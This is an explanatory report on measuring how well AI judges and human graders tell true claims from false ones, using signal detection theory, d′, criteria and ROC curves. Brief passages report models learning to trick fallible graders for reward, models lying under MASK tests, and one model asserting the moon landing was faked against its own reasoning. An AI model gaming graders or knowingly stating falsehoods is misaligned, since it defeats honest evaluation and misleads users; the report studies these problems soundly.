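# Measuring how accurately AI classifiers and human graders tell true claims from false ones

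## What a truthfulness grader does and how its errors are counted

A truthfulness grader is a person or an automated system that reads a claim and labels it true or false. In AI research, the claims mostly come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write fluently whether or not their facts are right. To estimate how often a model is wrong, developers give a grader a sample of the model's claims and count the labels. But graders also make mistakes. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, describes those mistakes. It separates a grader's ability to distinguish between true and false claims from the grader's tendency to answer "false" whatever the claim.

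### Claims, graders and the uses of a label

The basic unit is one claim, an assertion that is either true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A short factual answer usually contains one claim and needs one label. A long answer can contain dozens, which have to be separated before grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test report published with that model, describes one way to separate and grade them. An earlier model, o3, lists the factual claims in an answer. Other copies of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, look them up on the web and mark each one true, false or unsure.

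People can do the same work, but slowly. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators read each question and the whole answer, inspected the evidence, and recorded the passage that supported each verdict. They labeled opinions and other statements with no truth value "Unevaluable". The work cost about $7.50 a claim because nobody had checked these claims before. At that rate, checking 10,000 claims costs $75,000, and a developer comparing several versions of a model pays again for each version.

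Automatic graders include LLM judges and trained classifiers. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a claim along with instructions for labelling it. A trained classifier is usually a smaller model that makes one narrow judgement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares seven LLM judges with such a classifier. The classifier takes the reference answer from a quiz dataset and estimates the probability that a model's answer follows from it. If the probability is below 0.5, the answer is counted as a hallucination, the field's word for a fluent statement that is made up or wrong.

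Developers use the labels to score models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and to monitor models that the public is already using. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that the main GPT-5 model had a hallucination rate 26% lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, as measured by an LLM judge with web access. Developers also use labels in training to reward answers that the grader approves. A grader's mistakes can then affect the model's behavior as well as its score, because the model can learn to exploit them. The same system card warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because a successful trick earns a high reward.

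*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a review of research on measuring how uncertain models are, found that researchers rarely validate their automatic judges of correctness against human judgement. OpenAI did have people assess the claims that its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. But an agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the grader more often accepted claims that people rejected or the reverse, which matters for most purposes.

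### False claims and lies

A truthfulness grader checks whether a claim is true, which is easily confused with whether the speaker believes it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker makes to get someone to believe it. They define inaccuracy as holding a false belief. A model that misremembers a date and reports it sincerely has made a false claim without lying. Conversely, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" to mislead has lied, but a grader should still label the claim true.

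To measure lying, one needs to know what the model believes as well as what it says. Ren and colleagues first put a model in a situation that gives it an incentive to misstate a fact, then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A high truthfulness score is therefore poor evidence of honesty, though Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present it as evidence of honesty.

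Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports factual accuracy and honesty separately. One test asks factual questions and grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. In the other, MASK, Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed its instructions and wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. A truthfulness grader only has to label the moon-landing claim false. Assessing the reasoning behind the claim requires a different test.

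### The four possible outcomes

To score a grader, researchers need a set of claims that they have already established as true or false by some other method. These established labels are the ground truth. The grader also labels each claim true or false, so there are four possible outcomes for each claim.

| | Grader labels it "false" | Grader labels it "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is false** | Hit (rate H) | Miss (rate 1 − H) |
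| **Claim is true** | False alarm (rate F) | Correct rejection (rate 1 − F) |

The names come from signal detection theory, where the signal is whatever the observer is looking for. From here on, the signal is a false claim. H is the share of false claims that the grader catches, and F is the share of true claims that it wrongly labels false. A perfect grader has H = 1 and F = 0. The table has four cells but only two independent rates, one for each row, because a grader that catches 80% of false claims misses the other 20%.

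These error counts assume that the ground truth is correct, and sometimes it isn't. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a particular false claim in a model's answers and then tested whether LLM judges noticed it. The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the claim, and these flags were counted as false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of them, they found no genuine false alarms, and in 22 cases the judge had caught some other real error.

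### What other papers mean by "false positive"

Much of the literature uses "true positive", "false positive" and so on instead of "hit" and "miss". "Positive" means whatever the researcher decided to look for, so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors in different papers. Valjakka and colleagues look for hallucinations, so their false positive is a correct answer that the grader labels as a hallucination, which this report calls a false alarm. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, looks for correct solutions, so its false positive is "judging an incorrect solution as correct", which this report calls a miss. Such errors make up roughly 60–65% of the mistakes of its three best judges. Anyone who reads that figure using the first definition will wrongly conclude that the judges are too harsh rather than too lenient.

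Signal detection terms can also be reversed, depending on what counts as the signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, treat a correct answer as the signal, so accepting a wrong answer is a "false alarm" and rejecting one is a "correct rejection". This report treats the error as the signal, so it calls these a miss and a hit. Either choice is valid, but the second seems natural for work on truthfulness, where the aim is usually to find errors.

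Converting from one convention to the other takes some arithmetic as well as renaming. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions and reports 0.90% false positives and 10.80% false negatives. Its false positives are wrong answers that the judge accepted, so they are misses here. Both figures are percentages of all the answers, whereas H and F are each calculated from one row of the table. The human raters found 28.0% of the answers wrong, and the judge caught 27.1 of those percentage points, so H = 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. The raters found the other 72.0% right, and the judge rejected 10.8 of those points, so F = 10.8/72.0 = 0.15. The judge therefore rejected about one right answer in seven, even though the paper reports a false-positive rate below 1%.

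### Equal accuracy, different errors

The most common summary of a grader is its accuracy, the share of all claims that it labels correctly. Two graders can have the same accuracy but make different mixes of errors. For example, two hypothetical graders each label the same 200 claims, 100 false and 100 true. Grader A has H = 0.80 and F = 0.20, and Grader B has H = 0.62 and F = 0.02, so both have an accuracy of 0.80.

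| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| **Grader B** | 62 | 38 | 2 | 98 | 160 of 200 (80%) |

A and B are equally accurate, but they make different errors. A labels 100 claims false and is wrong about 20 of them, while B labels only 64 false and is wrong about 2. However, B misses 38 false claims and A misses 20. Someone who wants to delete suspect sentences without a human check would probably prefer B, because its "false" labels are nearly always right. Someone screening claims for a human editor might well prefer A, because a false alarm takes the editor a few minutes to check, while a missed false claim gets published.

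Accuracy also doesn't show why the two graders differ. B might be better at telling true claims from false ones, more reluctant to answer "false", or both. In signal detection theory, d′ measures the first, called discrimination, and the criterion c measures the second, called bias.

Real graders show a similar pattern. Cai and colleagues gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with a plausible explanation. Without explanations, the judges caught 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When the answer came with the step-by-step reasoning a model had written for it, they caught 28.6%, about a third fewer. The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, so they also rejected fewer right ones. F fell from 23.3% to 11.7%, which nearly offset the loss on wrong answers, and average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For one judge,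 Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though it missed more errors.

Accuracy's second weakness is that it depends on the mix of true and false claims. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true. A grader that labels every claim true without reading it scores 90%, although it catches none of the 100 false claims. Its H is 0, and its F is also 0 because it never labels a claim false. Grader A, with its rates unchanged, catches 80 of the false claims but scores only 80%, so accuracy ranks it below the grader that labels everything true. Grader B, which tied with A on the balanced set, now scores 94.4%.

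The mix of true and false claims varies a lot in practice. Among the answers Valjakka and colleagues collected, human annotators found hallucinations in 72.3% of answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset and 30.3% of answers to questions from TriviaQA. A grader that marks every answer true would be about 28% accurate on the first and 70% on the second. The mix doesn't affect H and F, at least when the claims are of similar difficulty, because each rate is calculated from only true claims or only false ones.

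Some real judges come close to the rubber stamp. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) examined LLM judges that checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback and less than 25% of the invalid. If invalid feedback is the signal, F is below 0.04 and H is below 0.25. On a set where 90% of the items were valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of about 89% despite missing 75% of the invalid items.

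### Where signal detection theory came from

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the central idea to Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations) in the nineteenth century. A person who repeatedly lifts a 20-gram weight and an 18-gram weight will occasionally feel that the lighter one is heavier. Fechner attributed these errors to random noise in the nervous system, which alters the sensation itself, so the person is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

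Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* uses the operator of an early radar set in the Second World War as its classic example. The operator has to decide whether a faint spot of light on a round screen is an aircraft or interference. One who reports every spot will miss no aircraft but will send up many fighters for nothing. Counting only the aircraft reported would give this operator a perfect score. Wixted makes the same point with a memory test in which a person who answers "yes" to all 25 faces from an earlier list scores 100% but might remember none of them. Only the answers to new faces can show whether the person remembers the old ones, and Wixted notes that researchers still leave out new items surprisingly often.

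Engineers and psychologists both published formal versions of the theory in 1954. Medical researchers adopted its methods in the 1970s and 1980s to judge how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. The methods are now standard in machine learning.

A grader of claims is in much the same position as the radar operator. The claim is either true or false, the evidence is imperfect, and the grader needs some threshold of suspicion for labeling it "false". Instructions and the consequences of each kind of mistake can shift that threshold, so two graders who know the same things may still label claims quite differently.

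## Measuring discrimination and bias with d′ and the criterion

Signal detection theory calculates a grader's discrimination and bias from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The calculation relies on fairly strong assumptions about the evidence, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test them.

### Evidence, bell curves and a threshold

The model assumes that everything a grader notices about a claim combines into one number, the strength of the evidence that the claim is false. Landy's chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy street at night, where a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline together suggest that someone is approaching. A grader might similarly combine an odd date with a half-remembered fact. The model works whether or not researchers can observe the number. They can when a trained classifier outputs a probability, but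 a person's feeling of doubt is visible only to that person.

The evidence varies from claim to claim. Some true claims sound wrong, such as "Teaching at Oxford began before the Aztecs founded their capital", and the false claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" sounds right to many people. Graders are also inconsistent, since people's attention drifts and a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A measure of discrimination therefore describes a grader on a particular set of claims, and the same grader will do worse on a harder set.

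We assume that the evidence for true claims and the evidence for false claims each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the two curves are equally wide. The curve for false claims lies further to the right because false claims give more evidence of falsity on average, but the curves overlap. The grader sets a threshold and answers "false" whenever the evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the area under the false-claim curve to the right of the threshold, and F is the same share for the true-claim curve.

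Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a grader has to reduce the overlap between the curves to catch more false claims while wrongly rejecting fewer true ones.

The model requires only that some rescaling of the scores would make both curves normal and equally wide while keeping the claims in the same order. Such a rescaling changes neither H nor F. A classifier's probabilities can therefore satisfy the assumption, even though they stop at 0 and 1 and so can't form true bell curves themselves.

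### Deriving d′ and c

The evidence scale has its zero at the average true claim, and its unit is the standard deviation of the curves. The distance from 0 to the average false claim is d′, and k is the grader's threshold on the same scale.

The calculation uses the function z to convert proportions into positions on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.80) = 0.84 because 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0.84. By symmetry, z(0.20) = −0.84, and z(0.50) = 0. The function Φ converts positions back into proportions.

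The share of true claims above the threshold is F = Φ(−k), so k = −z(F). The false-claim curve has the same shape but is centered on d′, so H = Φ(d′ − k) and z(H) = d′ − k. Substituting for k gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The two curves cross halfway between their centers, at d′/2. A grader with its threshold there favors neither answer. The criterion c is the distance of the actual threshold from that neutral point:

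c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The grader leans toward "true" if c is positive and toward "false" if c is negative. A d′ of 0 means the grader can't tell true claims from false ones. If H or F is 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts before using the formulas.

The two graders from the earlier example, which were both right about 160 of 200 claims, now look different:

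| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| **Grader B** | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −2.05 | 2.36 | 0.87 |

If the model's assumptions hold, B is better than A at telling true claims from false ones and is more biased toward answering "true".

Swapping which class counts as the signal doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues treat real news as the signal in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, so a positive c in their work means reluctance to call a story real. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. Landy measures c from the center of the noise curve, which would give B a value of 2.05 instead of 0.87.

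### A new threshold or better evidence

Given d′ and c, one can predict how a grader would perform at a different threshold by running the formulas backwards:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

If its threshold were moved to c = 0, B would have H = Φ(1.18) = 0.88 and F = 0.12. Its accuracy on a balanced set of claims would rise from 80% to about 88%, with no change in d′.

A can't improve by moving its threshold, which is already neutral. A neutral threshold is best when half the claims are false and both errors matter equally. At B's criterion of 0.87, A would catch only 49% of false claims and its accuracy would fall to 72%. If A were strict enough to match B's 2% false-alarm rate, it would catch 36% of false claims, compared with B's 62%. To do better, A needs better evidence, which might come from a more capable model, a search engine or more time per claim.

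Wixted gives the reverse example, in which two people have equal discrimination but unequal accuracy. One recognizes 84% of the faces from an earlier list and mistakes 16% of new faces for old ones. The other recognizes 98% but mistakes half of the new faces for old ones. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0. The second person is less accurate because they call faces familiar too readily, so retraining their memory would not address the cause.

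Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in bias, so remedies for failing perception don't help. In the 1940s, radiologists found that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because their thresholds differed. They were later told to check all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

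Developers can move the threshold of a classifier that outputs a probability by changing one number. An LLM judge that only answers "true" or "false" has no such number, so developers reword its instructions and hope that this doesn't change its discrimination. Some indirect evidence suggests that rewording affects the criterion more than discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared eight families of system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) across 13 models. With other factors set aside, prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d′. But the experiment was about refusals, and prompts may affect judgements of truth differently.

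Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small language models answer trivia questions and used the average log-probability each model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. A prompt asking for caution moved the criterion of the two instruction-trained models by at most 0.11, but reduced their discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also changed both. Anyone who rewords a judge's instructions should probably measure d′ again.

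### The best threshold for given prevalence and costs

A neutral threshold is only best under particular conditions. To find the best one in general, start with the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a given amount of evidence comes from false claims with how often it comes from true ones. On the plot, it is the height of the false-claim curve divided by the height of the true-claim curve. At the grader's threshold this ratio is called β, and for two equally wide normal curves

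ln β = d′(k − d′/2) = c·d′.

Grader A has β = 1, so it answers "false" whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a false claim than from a true one. Grader B has ln β = 0.87 × 2.36 = 2.06, or β of about 7.9, so it answers "false" only when the evidence is at least 7.9 times as likely to come from a false claim as from a true one.

Suppose that a share p of the claims are false and that correct labels cost nothing. After seeing the evidence, the grader can work out the probability that the claim is false. Answering "false" risks a false alarm, with an expected cost equal to the probability that the claim is true times the cost of a false alarm. Answering "true" risks a miss, with an expected cost equal to the probability that the claim is false times the cost of a miss. The grader should answer "false" when that is the cheaper risk. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the likelihood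 ratio reaches

β\* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss],

and the best criterion is c\* = ln β\*/d′.

If 10% of claims are false and the two errors are equally bad, β\* is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and ln β\* is 2.20. Grader A's best criterion is then 2.20/1.68 = 1.31, a strong bias toward "true". On 1,000 claims, the neutral criterion would produce 20 misses and 180 false alarms. The biased criterion would produce 68 misses and 14 false alarms, reducing total errors from 200 to 82. Labeling every claim true would produce 100 errors, so most of A's improvement comes from labeling fewer claims false.

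Grader B's best criterion under the same conditions is 0.93, close to the 0.87 it already uses. The bias that lowered B's accuracy by eight percentage points on the balanced set is nearly optimal when one claim in ten is false.

Other conditions call for very different thresholds:

| Share of claims that are false | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Grader A's best c | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
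| 50% | Equal | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | Equal | 1.31 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9 times | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 20 times | −0.47 | 91% | 36% |
| 1% | Equal | 2.73 | 3% | 0.02% |

The row with a cost ratio of 20 might describe a publisher that needs five minutes to check a false alarm and 100 minutes to correct a published error. A should then lean toward "false", although nine claims in ten are true. In the last row, false claims are so rare that A's evidence is hardly ever strong enough to justify calling a claim false, and the policy that minimizes total errors catches almost none of them. If that seems unacceptable, the two kinds of error probably aren't equally serious.

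The formula also implies that a weaker grader should be more biased. Dividing by a smaller d′ gives a larger c\*, and a grader with no useful evidence should always choose whichever answer does less harm on average. So one can't tell whether a large c is a fault without knowing what the grader is for. The best threshold also depends on the source of the claims. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a grader with A's discrimination should use a criterion of −0.57 on the HotpotQA answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, most of which contained hallucinations, and 0.50 on their TriviaQA answers, most of which did not.

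People don't follow this rule very well. Landy says airport baggage screeners and radiologists are in an especially difficult position because bombs and tumors are rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one is very harmful, which favors a low criterion. In experiments that vary the rewards or the prevalence, people generally move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. One explanation is that they misjudge probabilities. Another is that the noise in their evidence isn't normally distributed, in which case the formula gives the wrong optimum and people may be doing better than they appear to.

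### Evidence that varies more for one kind of claim

The formula for d′ assumes that the curves for true and false claims are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this the more suspect of its two main assumptions. False claims could easily vary more than true ones, for example if they range from absurd inventions to dates that are wrong by a year.

To allow for this, let s be the standard deviation of the evidence for true claims divided by that for false claims. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the true-claim curve then moves it by s standard deviations of the false-claim curve. If a grader uses several thresholds, the points on a plot of z(H) against z(F) lie on a straight line with slope s, which is 1 in the equal-variance model.

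A natural measure of discrimination for this case is d_a, the distance between the centers of the curves divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. In terms of the two rates,

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)].

When s = 1, this reduces to d′. When s differs from 1, d′ changes with the threshold even though the evidence stays the same. Take a grader with A's rates and suppose s = 0.8, a typical value in experiments on human recognition memory:

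| | H | F | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold** | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| **Middle threshold** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| **High threshold** | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.93 | 1.67 |

A researcher who used d′ would conclude that stricter instructions had improved the grader's discrimination, when they had only made it stricter. If the evidence from true claims were instead more variable, by the same ratio, d′ would fall from 1.68 at the middle threshold to 1.38 at the high one, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that discrimination had worsened.

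This complicates the comparison between A and B. The line through their two points has a slope of 0.44. If the evidence from false claims were about 2.3 times as variable as the evidence from true claims, A and B could have the same discrimination and differ only in their thresholds. That difference in spread would be extreme, but we can't rule it out with only one H and F for each grader. Estimating s requires several thresholds for the same grader, usually from confidence ratings, which also produce an ROC curve (a plot of H against F as the threshold moves).

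In tests of language models, Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. The evidence for correct answers was more variable, generally about 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as for incorrect ones. He suggests that correct answers range from well learned to barely learned, while wrong answers cluster in between. With false claims as the signal, this means s is above 1, whereas A and B would be equivalent only with a value below 1. The result comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assessing their own answers, so it may not apply to large LLM judges. His automatic scoring also missed about 30% of matches to the accepted answers, so it counted some correct answers as wrong.

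When the two curves have unequal widths, they cross twice, because the wider one is higher at both extremes. An ideal grader would therefore use two thresholds, answering "false" both when the evidence of falsity was very strong and when it was extremely weak. With s = 0.8, the second threshold makes no practical difference, because the second crossing is 7.7 standard deviations below the average true claim. The second threshold starts to matter in Landy's illustration, where one curve is three times as wide as the other.

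### Models and measures without bell curves

Some researchers prefer to avoid the normal curve. The smallest change is to replace it with the logistic curve, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes this version, which the psychologist Duncan Luce developed. Its measure of discrimination is half the difference between the log-odds of H and the log-odds of F. This is 1.39 for A and 2.19 for B, so B still discriminates better. At a neutral threshold, B would reach 90% accuracy under the logistic model, compared with 88% under the normal model.

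Threshold theories are a more radical alternative because they drop the idea of graded evidence. In these theories, a grader either detects something about a claim or guesses. Suppose that A and B each recognize 60% of true claims and 60% of false claims for certain, and guess about the rest. If A guesses "false" half the time, its hit rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. If B guesses "false" one time in 20, its rates are 0.62 and 0.02. These are the rates in the original example. On this theory A and B are equally good, and no change in B's guessing would raise its accuracy on a balanced set above 80%.

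Plain accuracy also implies the threshold theory. On a balanced set, it equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to a University of Birmingham handout, so two graders with the same H − F have the same accuracy. Wixted argues that every accuracy measure based on one pair of rates implies some theory of the underlying evidence, even if people chose the measure to avoid theory. He favors graded evidence because people can report degrees of confidence, which an all-or-nothing signal doesn't easily explain. The threshold theory might better fit a grader that searches a database and finds either a matching record or nothing.

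The theories predict different results, so we can test them by moving B's threshold, grading the claims again and seeing whether accuracy rises to nearly 90% or stays at 80%.

The best-known measure that claims to need no assumption about the curves is A′, which for H ≥ F is

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from one point by averaging the smallest and largest areas that the point allows. A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.895. Equal-variance normal curves would give areas of 0.88 and 0.95, so the size of B's lead depends heavily on the method. Stanislaw and Todorov report that some specialists reject A′, while others think it may beat d′ when the curves have unequal widths. The matching measures of bias have a more basic problem. Kornbrot notes that the established ones always rank graders in the same order as one of the logistic model's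 bias measures, so they aren't really free of assumptions.

The psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan went further and argued that the standard measures of both discrimination and bias were fatally flawed. Kornbrot tested his objections on data from his own experiment, in which four people judged the lengths of lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. As she moved the cut-off along the confidence scale, d′ varied more than it should have. A′ was steadier for most participants, though she knew of no theoretical reason for this. But d′ at the participants' actual cut-off was almost identical to the estimate from their whole ROC curve. Balakrishnan's own bias measure was the only one that did not show participants' bias changing with rewards and prevalence.

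The choice of measure affects what researchers conclude. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008) used simulations to test how often common measures show a difference in discrimination where none exists. These error rates were often unacceptably high, and they were lowest when the measure matched the process that generated the data.

Another objection is that the model treats the threshold as fixed. Landy cites experiments in which people's thresholds drifted during a session. Since a grader's answer depends only on the gap between the evidence and the threshold, a varying threshold has the same effect as noisier evidence and lowers the measured d′. If A's threshold varied with a standard deviation half that of its evidence, its measured d′ of 1.68 would correspond to a true value of 1.88. A could then reach about 83% accuracy on the balanced set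 just by keeping its threshold constant, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that it needs better evidence.

### Choosing the false claim from a pair

Researchers who only want to measure discrimination can avoid much of this trouble by showing the grader two claims, one true and one false, and asking which is false. The grader can't favor "false" as an answer, because it must give that label to exactly one claim in each pair. It picks the claim with more evidence against it, so its criterion for judging single claims doesn't affect the choice.

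To see how the two tasks relate, consider the evidence for the false claim minus the evidence for the true one. On average this difference is d′. If the two pieces of evidence vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The grader is right whenever the difference is positive, so

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2), and d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

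Grader A should therefore choose correctly in 88% of pairs and Grader B in 95%. A scores higher on pairs than the 80% it gets on single claims because a pair supplies two pieces of evidence instead of one. Calculating discrimination directly from the paired task, with "the false claim is second" as the signal, gives a value √2 times the d′ for single claims. Unless this value is divided by √2, a grader tested on pairs will appear to have a d′ about 41% higher than an identical grader tested on single claims.

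In paired choice, the proportion correct also equals the area under the grader's ROC curve for single claims. This holds even when the evidence isn't normally distributed, provided the grader always picks the claim with more evidence against it. For that reason, Wixted recommends paired choice to researchers who want to compare two conditions without committing to a detailed theory, and considers percent correct a perfectly good measure for that comparison.

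Landy notes that people making paired choices often favor the first or the second item, although psychologists commonly describe the task as free of bias. Suppose a grader is right 95% of the time when the false claim comes first but only 75% of the time when it comes second. The average of 85% gives a d′ of 1.47. Using the two rates separately corrects for the preference and gives [z(0.95) + z(0.75)]/√2 = 1.64. Experimenters therefore need to put the false claim in each position equally often and record the results for each position separately.

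The independence assumption can also fail. If a pair consists of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the grader knows that at most one is true and can compare them directly. Its score may then poorly predict how well it would judge either claim alone. Cacioli found a large gap of roughly this kind when he had his models choose the correct answer from four options. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of 3.31, but its d_a was only 1.39 when he calculated it from the model's confidence in its own answers. However, d′ is hard to estimate from scores so close to 100%, and recognizing a right answer among alternatives may be easier than noticing that one's own answer is wrong.

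In practice, most graders see one claim at a time and have to set a threshold, which a paired test doesn't measure. A developer could use pairs to choose between two LLM judges, but would still need to test the chosen judge on single claims to find out how readily it answers "false". That test would need roughly the same proportions of true and false claims as the judge will be given in use.

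## Graders that give a score or a confidence rating

A label of "true" or "false" shows only which side of the threshold a claim fell on, but many graders can give more detailed ratings. A trained classifier outputs a probability, an LLM judge can give a score from 0 to 10, and a person can answer "probably false". Researchers can use these ratings to work out from a single test how a grader would perform at several thresholds, and to measure its discrimination without assuming that the ratings for true and false claims follow bell curves.

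### From ratings to an ROC curve

Suppose Grader A, which caught 80% of false claims and wrongly rejected 20% of true ones, now rates the same 200 claims on a six-point scale. We can turn the ratings into labels by picking a level and labelling a claim "false" if its rating is at least that suspicious. If only "certainly false" counts, H is 0.36 and F is 0.02. If "probably false" counts too, H is 0.58 and F is 0.07, and so on down the scale. *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) works through the same procedure for eyewitness memory.

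| Rating | False claims | True claims | H with the threshold here | F with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainly false** | 36 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| **Probably false** | 22 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| **Possibly false** | 22 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Possibly true** | 13 | 22 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| **Probably true** | 6 | 28 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| **Certainly true** | 1 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve starts at zero and joins these points, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. A grader that guesses produces a diagonal line, and a perfect grader produces a curve through the top left corner.

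The area under the curve, or AUC, is the sum of the areas of the strips between neighboring points. For example, the strip between "probably false" and "possibly false" is 0.13 wide and on average 0.69 high, so its area is 0.09. The six strips add up to 0.874. Equal-variance bell curves with A's d′ would give slightly more, 0.88, because straight lines between the points leave out a little of the area under the curve.

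AUC is also the chance that a random false claim gets a more suspicious rating than a random true one, with ties counting as half. The 100 false and 100 true claims form 10,000 pairs. The false claim has the more suspicious rating in 8,268 of them and the same rating in 952, which again gives an AUC of 0.874. Guessing gives 0.5. By common benchmarks, an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9 is "good" and anything higher is "excellent", but Riesthuis and colleagues advise against using these benchmarks because the AUC a grader needs depends on what it is used for.

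Some researchers treat true statements as the signal, as *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* does for human judgements of truth. Their hit rate is then 1 − F and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H, which flips the curve but leaves the AUC unchanged. A low false-alarm rate on their plot means that few false claims are judged true.

### Why subtracting average ratings misleads

A simpler way to summarize ratings is to subtract the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. Psychologists who study misinformation often do this. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that the result mixes how well people discriminate between true and false claims with how they use the scale. Higham had met this problem when marking undergraduate essays. He gave the average essay about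 70% in Canada, but lowered his marks in Britain, where the norm was nearer 62%, without changing his mind about which essays were good.

For example, suppose that two people have the same evidence about every claim, and that the average strength of this evidence differs by one standard deviation between true and false claims. Both use the neutral threshold, so each believes 69% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones. The first person rates the claims they believe 7 and the rest 1, which gives average ratings of 5.15 for true claims and 2.85 for false ones, a difference of 2.30. The second person uses 5 and 3 instead, which gives a difference of 0.77. The first person appears to discriminate three times as well, although the two agree about every claim.

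Higham and colleagues use all seven points of the scale in their own illustration, with the same separation between true and false news:

| Use of the scale | Average for true news | Average for fake news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral, ratings spread out** | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| **Reluctant to give high ratings** | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| **Neutral, mostly 1s and 7s** | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

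AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so a scale from 0 to 6 would give the same result as one from 1 to 7. The same mistake has affected real studies, including one of a game meant to protect players against fake news.

In reasoning experiments, people are more willing to accept an argument as valid when they find its conclusion believable. Many studies compared differences in acceptance rates and concluded that believability also changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes how Dube and colleagues then collected confidence ratings and plotted ROC curves. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on a single curve, so believability had shifted people's thresholds for accepting an argument without changing their discrimination.

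### What AUC leaves out

AUC covers every possible threshold, but a grader in use applies only one. Grader A would still have an AUC of 0.874 if someone set its threshold so high that it labeled every claim true.

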